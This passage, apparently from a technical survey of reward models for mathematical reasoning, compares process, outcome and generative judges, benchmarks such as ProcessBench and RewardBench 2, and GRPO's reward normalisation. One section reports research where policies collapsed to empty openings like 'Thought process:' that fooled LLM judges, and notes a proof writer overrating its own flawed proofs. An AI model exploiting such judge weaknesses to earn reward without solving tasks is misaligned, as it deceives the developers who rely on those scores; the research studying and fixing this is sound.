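Lightman and colleagues used far more human labels and the harder problems of MATH. Their models started from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. For each of 500 held-out problems, they sampled 1,860 solutions. They report that the process model's choice was right for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model's choice and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process model's lead grew with the number of samples. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 samples each, the process model's choice was right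 for 72.9% and the outcome model's for 63.8%.

The process model's lead of 5.8 points on MATH, or 29 problems, doesn't isolate the effect of step labels because the two models also learned from different solutions. The outcome model learned from 100 random samples per problem, while the process model used a much smaller set of solutions chosen for their convincing errors. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. They labeled the same solutions in three ways: with step labels from the large process model, with a single label from that model for the whole solution, and with a single label from checking the final answer.

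Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large model came next, ahead of answer checks, presumably because the large model rejected some solutions like C. The remaining advantage of step labels must come from showing where the error is. Most sampled solutions to a hard problem are wrong somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks a solution as wrong.

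This experiment favored step labels in its own way, because a process reward model supplied them, so they contained no human mistakes. Lightman and colleagues also graded every selected solution by its final answer, so their results don't show how often the reasoning was sound.

### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can locate errors. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each. A solution was kept only if three experts, out of at most five, agreed. This rule excluded about 30% of solutions, so the hardest cases to judge are probably missing.

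Solutions like C, which an answer matcher would reward despite a wrong step, were common. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

A model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often it identifies the first wrong step in a flawed solution and how often it accepts an error-free one. A model that accepts every solution therefore scores 0. The public process reward models of late 2024 averaged between 27 and 42, and a 7-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5. General language models asked to find the first error could do better, with GPT-4o scoring 61.9 and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scoring 87.9. Today's models are much stronger than o1-mini and would presumably score higher.

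The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes two other benchmarks. PRMBench labels the type of each error as well as its position, and MR-Ben extends the task of finding errors beyond mathematics to fields such as medicine and code.

### The Qwen team's lessons

Zhang and colleagues, who like the makers of ProcessBench work on Alibaba's Qwen models, first tried the Math-Shepherd recipe on a large scale and were disappointed. They then trained 7-billion-parameter process models on labels from different sources. The best-of-8 column gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks when each model chose among eight samples:

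| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion counts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completion counts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

A majority vote scored 66.2% on best-of-8, higher than any of them. On ProcessBench, the human labels gave the best results, although they were the smallest dataset and covered little beyond MATH problems.

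The two models trained on counts failed in opposite ways on Omni-MATH. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 95% of sound solutions but found only 4% of the errors. The model trained on Qwen's data found 12% of the errors but accepted just 54% of sound solutions. A model would be likely to reject sound work if correct steps on hard problems in its training data often received a 0 because all eight completions failed.

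The last three rows rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. The best-of-8 differences are only about a point, but Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the reversal. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so it rewards a model for accepting C. If the eight samples are one C and seven Bs, a strict process model gives them all low scores and may well pick a B. Optimising for best-of-N can therefore make a process model more like an outcome model. Four public process models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually holds the answer, in more than 40% of responses.

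To fix this, they kept a solution only when the completion counts and the language model judge put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed. A model trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the labels from completion counts. It did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, so at this scale the filter reduced the data needed but didn't improve on the judge. The filter presumably works because the two methods make different mistakes, with the counts misled by completions that reach the right answer by luck and the judge by plausible wording.

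Hard and soft labels performed about equally on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were much better after filtering. A soft label gives many correct steps a target below 1, which makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart. For hard labels, the best rule was the most lenient one, which counted a step as correct if any of the eight completions succeeded.

Completions from C's steps usually reach the right answer, so the count shows no error. If the judge catches the error, the two methods disagree, so the filter probably removes most such solutions. The final models still learned to catch many of these errors, perhaps from similar mistakes in solutions with wrong answers. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM found 56% of the errors, the 72-billion-parameter version found 64.5%, and the model trained on PRM800K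 found 28%.

Overall, the two models scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, while an outcome model with 72 billion parameters scored only 38.9. The difference was much smaller when the models had to choose an answer. With eight samples per problem, the process model of the same size averaged 69.3% and the outcome model 68.9%. Eight samples leave less room for improvement than 1,860, since at least one of the eight was right for only 74.7% of the problems. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that process models are often better for selecting answers to multi-step problems, provided the step labels are reliable, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning.

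*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compared a new process reward model with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on ProcessBench. The new model did better on the MATH problems, but Qwen's model still had the best overall result, which the paper credits to the Qwen model's additional large-scale step labels. A model trained on pseudo-labels instead of real step annotations did very poorly.

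### Long chains of thought

Solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps and come from models that don't produce the long chains of thought of current reasoning models. Those chains often contain mistakes that the model later corrects. Suppose a model writes "12 pens make 2 groups. No, each group has 3 pens, so there are 4 groups", and then finishes like A. Under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, everything from the first sentence on gets labelled incorrect, even though the final argument is sound. A value label would hardly drop after the mistake, but it would also hardly drop in C, where nobody corrects the error.

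What counts as a step is also less obvious. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the divisions, because different models divide their solutions so differently. In a long chain, one paragraph may contain a whole failed attempt and the next only the word "wait". Liu and colleagues describe methods that merge neighbouring steps or divide the solution according to the model's confidence.

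Several designs from 2025 use more than one score. ReasonFlux-PRM, which Liu and colleagues present as a response to the long chains that models like DeepSeek-R1 produce, rates individual steps for quality, coherence and alignment, and separately rates the strategy of the whole chain. BiRM and DuaShepherd have two outputs for each step, one for correctness and one for the chance of eventual success. On the corrected chain above, the two outputs could differ at "2 groups" and agree again after the correction. On C, a good model would keep correctness low and the chance of success high, which a single number cannot express. These methods still need labels that distinguish errors the solution later corrects from errors it relies on.

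Reward models trained on good labels can still make errors on new formats. Liu and colleagues report that reward models often lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. A process model trained on short, tidy solutions may therefore misjudge long chains with many false starts.

A policy can also rate its own steps without step labels by using DPO's implicit reward. A step's score is the part of that reward that comes from the step's tokens, so the step scores add up to the implicit reward of the whole solution. According to Liu and colleagues, work on the ImplicitPRM method showed that a model trained only on whole-solution labels learns step scores of this kind. But the labels constrain only the total, which can be divided among the steps in many ways.

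Zhang and colleagues tested both stages of EurusPRM, two 7-billion-parameter models built on this idea. Both scored about 31 on ProcessBench, and they accepted only 42% and 44% of the fully correct solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems. When choosing among eight samples, they averaged about 62%, while a majority vote averaged 66.2%.

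## Reward models that write out their judgement

On ProcessBench, the reasoning model o1-mini found errors more reliably than reward models trained to score steps, probably because it could work through each solution in writing before judging it. A generative reward model can do this too, because it is a language model trained to give its judgement as text. A program then turns that text into a reward.

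A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so it has to detect the false "2 groups" in solution C without writing anything down. An untrained judge writes out its judgement, but it is a general-purpose language model that has instructions to judge and no training on examples of good and bad judgements.

### From text to a number

The simplest method is to ask the model whether the answer is correct and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. GenRM, the model that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, built at Google DeepMind, works this way. It can also write a check of the solution before it answers. The score then depends on what that check happens to contain, so the researchers sample $K$ checks, $v_1$ to $v_K$, and average:

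$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_i)$$

Suppose the model writes three checks of solution C. In two of them, it finds the false number of groups and ends with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10 for "Yes". In the third, it checks only the total and ends with 0.90. The average is 0.35, but a single check could have given a score as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.90.

Other judges write a grade, which a program reads from the text. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10. These coarse grades often tie, so the researchers sample up to 32 judgements and add up the grades. If a judge names the better of two responses instead, a developer can take a majority vote over repeated judgements. Repetition doesn't help with a scalar model because it gives a response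 the same score every time.

### How developers train the judge

GenRM's mathematical training data began with the problems in GSM8K. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and an answer matcher labelled them as correct or incorrect. The same model then wrote checks of these solutions using a correct reference solution, which makes errors easier to find. The researchers kept the checks whose verdict matched the label and fine-tuned much smaller Gemma models to write similar checks without the reference. They also trained these models to write correct solutions, which made them better at checking solutions.

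The filter can discard good checks. The answer matcher labels solution C as correct, so the filter throws out a check that catches the "2 groups" error and ends in "No". The researchers limit this problem by dropping any solution for which at least half of the checks contradict the answer matcher.

DeepSeek-GRM learned mainly by reinforcement learning. It writes criteria suited to the question, then a critique of the responses, and finally the grades. Its training has two stages:

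1. Existing models judge sets of responses whose best member is known. The judge learns to imitate the judgements that gave that response the top grade. The researchers leave out questions on which every attempt succeeded.
2. The judge writes its own judgements, and GRPO rewards it with +1 if the best response gets the highest grade and −1 otherwise.

In some first-stage examples, the model writing the judgement had a hint about which response was best. It then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, presumably because it no longer had to find the error to reach the right verdict. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar model to predict whether a judgement is right. When they sample 32 judgements, they count only the 16 that this model rates most likely to be right.

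Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped both the imitation stage and human labels in *J1*. They built 22,000 pairs in which the better response is known from how the pair was made. For 5,000 problems from MATH, one solution reaches the right answer and the other does not. For 17,000 chat prompts, the worse response answers a deliberately altered version of the prompt. Each verdict can therefore be checked, so the judge can be trained using GRPO with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

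This training raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of response pairs from mathematics, science, code and instruction following. The trained judges often worked out their own reference answer and compared the responses with it. A judge that does this can easily catch solution B, but solution C's total of 8 would match the reference answer.

### Comparisons with scalar models

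GenRM gives a fairly clean test of what writing out a judgement adds. On GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of problems in one attempt and 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter GenRM chose among 16 attempts. Zhang and colleagues then applied models trained on those grade-school problems to harder subjects, with 32 attempts per question. GenRM chose a correct answer for 56.1% of college mathematics questions, compared with 53.0% for a scalar model. In abstract algebra, the figures were 53.5% and 50.0%. These two subjects have only about 100 questions each, so the differences amount to three or four questions. GenRM without written checks did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so most of the gain seems to come from the writing.

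In one example, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for buying both, and a solution gives the total as 8 dollars. The scalar model scored this solution 0.999. GenRM calculated the correct total of 16 dollars and scored the solution 0.0015.

DeepSeek-GRM did less well on correctness. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar Bradley–Terry model from the same 27-billion-parameter base on all the compatible data:

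| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The generative model has the better average, but the scalar model scores higher on PPE Correctness, the column closest to reasoning, even when the generative model uses 32 judgements. A written judgement probably helps only if the judge can follow the problem. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that how well a language model judges answers to mathematics and code problems is closely linked to how well it solves them. It also concludes that generative models typically beat scalar ones with the same base model at selecting among samples,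 so DeepSeek-GRM's result on correctness may be an exception.

Training on relevant examples can matter more than writing out a judgement. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on research ideas, using peer reviews and later citations as evidence of quality. Its 8-billion-parameter scalar model, trained on 19,670 pairs of ideas, picked the idea with better reviews 67.8% of the time. The best of 23 other judges, a prompted Qwen3.8-27B, did so 62.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 58.0%, and a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 49.0%, no better than guessing. None of the other judges had trained on these pairs, so the result is weak evidence about which format is better. It does show that a capable model's written reasoning can't fully replace examples of the judgements a developer wants.

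Writing out judgements also takes a lot of compute. In the college mathematics test, GenRM wrote 32 checks for each of 32 solutions, or 1,024 checks per question, while the scalar model needed 32 short scoring passes. On MATH, GenRM matched the scalar model's best-of-32 result with only 5 solutions per problem, but it still wrote 160 checks to do so. For systems that handle many requests, the survey suggests a cascade, in which a model that uses less compute handles most responses and passes on the rest.

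### Scoring one response or comparing two

A pointwise judge scores each response separately, while a pairwise judge compares two responses and picks the better one. Whitehouse and colleagues trained both kinds on the same pairs. Their pointwise judge grades each response from 0 to 10 and receives a reward if it gives the better response of a pair the higher grade.

Pairwise judges have order bias, meaning their verdict depends on which response comes first. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B was right on 67.4% of JudgeBench pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other. On PPE Correctness, its verdict changed with the order in 44.1% of cases. Training that rewarded the model only when it was right in both orders reduced this to 28.7%. A pointwise judge that sees one response at a time can't have this bias, but it can give both responses the same grade, which the trained 8-billion-parameter judge did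 for 9.4% of pairs.

This pointwise judge ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly, while the pairwise judge was right in both orders for 43.9%. That comparison favours the pointwise judge, because the pairwise judge has to be right twice. With ties broken at random, the pointwise judge would be right about 58.5% of the time, close to the pairwise judge's 58.3% for a single order. With 70 billion parameters, the figures are 71.9% and 72.6%. The two formats seem about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the pointwise judge leaves fewer cases undecided.

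Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with a judge preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match. Giving each response a single grade prevents such cycles, but if the judge's preferences really are circular, the grades only hide the conflict.

The number of calls matters most in reinforcement learning, where every response in a group needs a reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get rewards from pairwise comparisons. Comparing every response with every other in both orders takes $n(n-1)$ calls for $n$ responses. Comparing one randomly chosen response with each of the others in both orders takes $2(n-1)$. For a group of eight, the first method takes 56 calls and the second takes 14, while a pointwise judge needs 8.

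The meaning of a pointwise score depends on how the model was trained. J1's pointwise judge would get the same reward for grades of 8 and 6 as for grades of 4 and 2, so a 6 has no fixed meaning, just as a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero. GenRM's probability of "Yes", however, has a fixed meaning because GenRM was trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, like an outcome reward model trained as a classifier.

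### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one. The reward is usually the share of criteria met, weighted by importance if some matter more. A rubric for the pen problem might look like this:

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 4 groups of 3 pens | Yes | No | No |
| Charges 2 dollars per group | Yes | No | No |
| Gives a total of 8 dollars | Yes | No | Yes |
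| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The policy learned nothing from a group of four As and four Cs when GRPO used an answer matcher. This rubric gives each A an advantage of +1 and each C an advantage of −1, so the policy moves from C towards A.

But a rubric can penalise sound solutions that use a different method. "3 pens cost 2 dollars, so 6 cost 4 and 12 cost 8" is correct, but a literal reading of the rubric gives it 0.33, the same score as C. Criteria such as "each step follows from the one before" avoid this problem, but the judge still has to do the difficult part, which is checking whether each step follows.

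A judge can also write the criteria itself, as DeepSeek-GRM does. Liu and colleagues tested how much the quality of the criteria matters on a set of difficult chat comparisons. An untrained Gemma-2-27B picked the better response 59.1% of the time without written criteria, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with a selection of criteria written by GPT-4o. The last figure is probably too high, because the researchers selected criteria that had led to the right verdict on the test questions. Aggarwal and colleagues regard rubrics as a special case of a reasoning judge, which can form suitable criteria as it reads, without fixed scoring rules.

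### A grader for proofs

Generative judges matter most when matching final answers can't show whether a response is correct. Proofs, for example, often have no final answer to compare. A formal proof checker can verify a proof only if the proof is written in the checker's formal language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, then used it as the reward model for a model that writes proofs.

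The grader follows a rubric for the whole proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with sound overall logic but small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample of them. The grader lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a grade $s'$. If the expert's grade is $s$ and the grader's output has the required format, the reward is $1-|s'-s|$.

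With this reward, the grader can earn full marks for a flawed proof by giving the right grade, even if the faults it reports don't exist. The researchers therefore used examples of the grader's reports, marked by experts, to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. Multiplying the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. The true gain may be smaller, because the grader was trained to score well with the same model that measured the improvement.

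The proof writer also has to grade its own work. Without training for this, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. Its reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof that the writer calls perfect earns 0. The same proof with an honest and accurate self-assessment earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Honesty pays, but finding and fixing the errors pays far more.

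As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. The researchers had the grader read each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every report that claimed a fault. If enough reports with the lowest grade held up, the proof got that grade. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults in any report, the proof got a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or had experts label them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

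Repeated reading works well against errors that the grader sometimes misses. If one reading catches a flaw 10% of the time, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is about 0.1%. But repeated reading doesn't help if the grader never recognises the flaw, and the automatic procedure would then label the flawed proof as perfect.

The best evidence for the system comes from human experts, who marked its proofs for three competitions. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing, because for each problem the search began by generating 64 proofs and grading each one 64 times, for 4,096 gradings in total, and then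 refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The system also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own grader marked those proofs, so that comparison is much weaker evidence.

### Training the judge on the policy's own responses

A judge can be accurate on other models' responses but misjudge those of the policy it is meant to train. On-policy reward modelling addresses this by training the judge on samples from that policy. Aggarwal and colleagues did this for Qwen3-1.7B, using problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 responses to each problem, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B labelled them right or wrong. The researchers balanced the labels, leaving 18,774 examples, then used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B as the judge, which reasons about each response and predicts its label.

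This judge then supplied the reward for training the small model. It worked better than judges trained on other models' responses, and better than a prompted GPT-OSS-120B, even though that model had provided the labels. The researchers also found that the judge has to be considerably stronger than the policy. Their judge had about 19 times as many parameters as the policy and took 128 high-end GPUs to train, compared with 64 for the policy.

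In other experiments, they gave the judge a reference answer and asked only whether the policy's answer was equivalent to it. Even this can be difficult when the answer is a matrix, a set or a piecewise function. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on such problems with three different checkers and measured its average score across several benchmarks:

| Checker | Score after training (13.3 before) |
|---|---|
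| math-verify, a rule-based program | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a small trained judge | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.8 |

When the training answers were mostly plain numbers, the same three checkers gave similar results, between 28.7 and 30.5. The small judge's failure is surprising because it agreed with human labels on 82.7% of 168 disputed answers, far more often than math-verify did. A judge's accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work for training a policy.

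### Openings that earn a pass

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in their judge when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the reference answer and only had to check whether the response matched it. It kept marking the policy's responses correct even as they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step."

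The researchers then tried ten such empty responses on a range of judges. On GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 90.9% of the time, GPT-4o 21.1% and Claude 4 Sonnet 2.6%. Every judge was vulnerable on at least one dataset. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, accepted a single blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist these particular phrases.

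The small judge that made Qwen3-4B-Base worse has the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space for 66.8% of MATH problems and "Thought process:" for 87.0% of AIME problems. A policy trained with this judge could get reward for such responses without solving the problems, which may be why the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.4%.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a vote over five judgements did not reliably reduce false passes. For Qwen2.5-72B, it cut them from 51.4% to 5.3% on a dataset of general questions but raised them from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. For the 7-billion-parameter version, they rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K. The judge may be solving the problem itself, finding that its own answer matches the reference, and passing the response without checking it. That would fit with the effect of removing the question from the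 prompt, which cut the larger judge's false passes to zero on GSM8K and to 2.8% on MATH. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question anyway, they fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Training on examples of the trick worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary judging examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, even though none of them appeared in the added data. Its agreement with human judgements on real responses remained high. But the added examples were all openings, and the researchers note that closing phrases, such as claims to have checked the work, might also fool a judge.

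## Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A judge can agree well with people and still make a policy worse, as the small general-verifier model did with Qwen3-4B-Base. A reward model's accuracy is how often its ranking matches the labels on a fixed set of responses. Its value as a teacher is how much a policy improves by training on its scores. Developers usually choose reward models by accuracy because measuring it takes far less compute than training a policy.

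### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. RM-Bench also scores reward models on pairs.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from chatbot users. A typical item has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. The researchers checked all 183 mathematics items by hand. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench, though the four-response format could account for much of the drop. A model that ranks the right response above any one wrong response 90% of the time will rank it above all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons are independent.

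Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. One small part of RewardBench 2 also takes their size into account. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### How well accuracy predicts training results

A reward model's accuracy is a good predictor of how well it performs in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) likewise reports that reward models with higher scores on its test produce larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so no reward model can do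 better than one that ranks every response correctly.

The link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning is weaker. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the measure of true quality and the other nine as proxies for it. They then measured how much of the possible gain in true quality a policy achieved by optimising each proxy. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. For mathematics prompts alone, it was 0.61 for best-of-N but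 only 0.15 for PPO. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted PPO's results in mathematics better (0.31) than accuracy on mathematics prompts did.

Those ten models differed only in label noise. Public reward models also differ in size, training data and starting model, and their accuracy is an even weaker predictor of how much training with them improves a language model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the standard of true quality. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

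Accuracy may mainly help to rule out bad reward models. When Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy by PPO with 17 reward models, the weakest ones gave worse results. But among the reward models that matched the policy's base model and training prompts, all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised the policy's average from 54.1 to about 60. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model or had trained on different prompts, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models.

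For generative judges, checking the written reasons may be more informative than checking the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) reports that verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also checks the judge's reasons had a correlation of 0.95. But the judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much.

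### The right order with tiny differences

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason why accuracy can mislead. Policy-gradient training needs differences between the scores of responses that the policy is likely to write. They measure these differences by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

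Suppose the right order for the pen solutions is A, then C, then B, and the policy writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Here are invented scores from three reward models:

| Reward model | A | C | B | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance | Push on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.16 | 0.150 |
| Flat | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.000016 | 0.0015 |
| Rough | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 0.11 | 0.132 |

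The last column is $\pi(A)\,(r(A)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. In the simplest policy, which has one adjustable number per response, training raises A's number at this rate. Flat ranks every pair correctly, but training with Rough raises A's number 88 times as fast.

With a KL penalty, longer training can't fix Flat's problem. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy writes A 99.6% of the time under Wide but 21.5% of the time under Flat, barely more than before training, because the penalty outweighs Flat's small rewards.

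Razin and colleagues prove that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. This holds for true quality as well as for the score being optimised. To rule out a gradient that starts small but grows quickly, they show that the higher derivatives are small too.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that scores response A high and responses B and C equally low is useful for a policy that sometimes writes A, but it gives a policy that never writes A the same low reward every time. GRPO's silent groups, in which every response gets the same reward, are the extreme case.

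To test the argument, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on chat prompts and treated a strong reward model's scores as true quality. They made a perfectly accurate but flat reward model by multiplying the true scores by 0.001 for half of the prompts. The flat model improved the policy much more slowly than learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. During roughly the first pass through the prompts, one learned reward model worked better than the true score. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

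Across six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after half a pass through the prompts, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The 0.83 is the most favourable result for variance; in four variants of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.41. High variance helps little if the scores are inaccurate. Of four reward models tested with Pythia-2.8B, the public model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest accuracy. The policy's score under it rose by 0.58, but true quality rose by only 0.09. A more accurate model with slightly lower variance raised true quality by 0.17.

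### What GRPO's division restores

The experiments with the flat model used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, and this undoes the shrinkage in the pen example. For a group with one A, one C and six Bs, Wide and Flat both give weights of +2.33 for A, +0.90 for C and −0.54 for each B. But implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). With a constant of 0.0001, Flat's weights are only about 3% smaller than Wide's.

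But the division also enlarges noise. Suppose all eight responses are equally good versions of A, and trivial differences in wording give four of them a score of 0.0101 and the other four 0.0099. GRPO gives the first four a weight of +1 and the other four −1, the same weights it would give four right and four wrong answers.

*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a run that failed this way. Rewards that should have been equal varied randomly by about 0.00001, and the division turned that variation into full-size advantages. Removing the division but keeping the subtraction fixed the problem. Small deliberate differences can have the same effect. *Learning When to Think* (2026) points out that when every answer in a group is correct, a slight length penalty produces full-size advantages, so training shifts towards shortening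 correct solutions.

Whether the division helps therefore depends on how reliable the score differences are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise, and argues that dividing hurts when the noise is large compared with the real differences in quality. In its experiments, dropping the division improved results with noisy learned scores and made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound, in which the minimum error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

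*MMR1* (2025) argues that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee larger improvements under GRPO. For right-or-wrong rewards, this fits Bay and Yearick's result that GRPO's update is proportional to the standard deviation. With such rewards, low variance means that nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. But shrinking every score by the same factor also lowers the variance, and this hardly changes GRPO's update.

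GRPO largely solves the problem when scores are compressed but reliable, and makes it worse when scores are close because the reward model can't distinguish the responses. The perfectly accurate flat model has compressed scores, since multiplying a prompt's scores by 0.001 preserves their relative differences. GRPO should undo nearly all of this compression, but Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with public reward models, so they didn't test this. They also tried multiplying all rewards by a constant under RLOO. Unsurprisingly, this didn't change the trends, because scaling every prompt's rewards equally leaves the compressed ones just as small relative to the others.

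### Scoring errors that help

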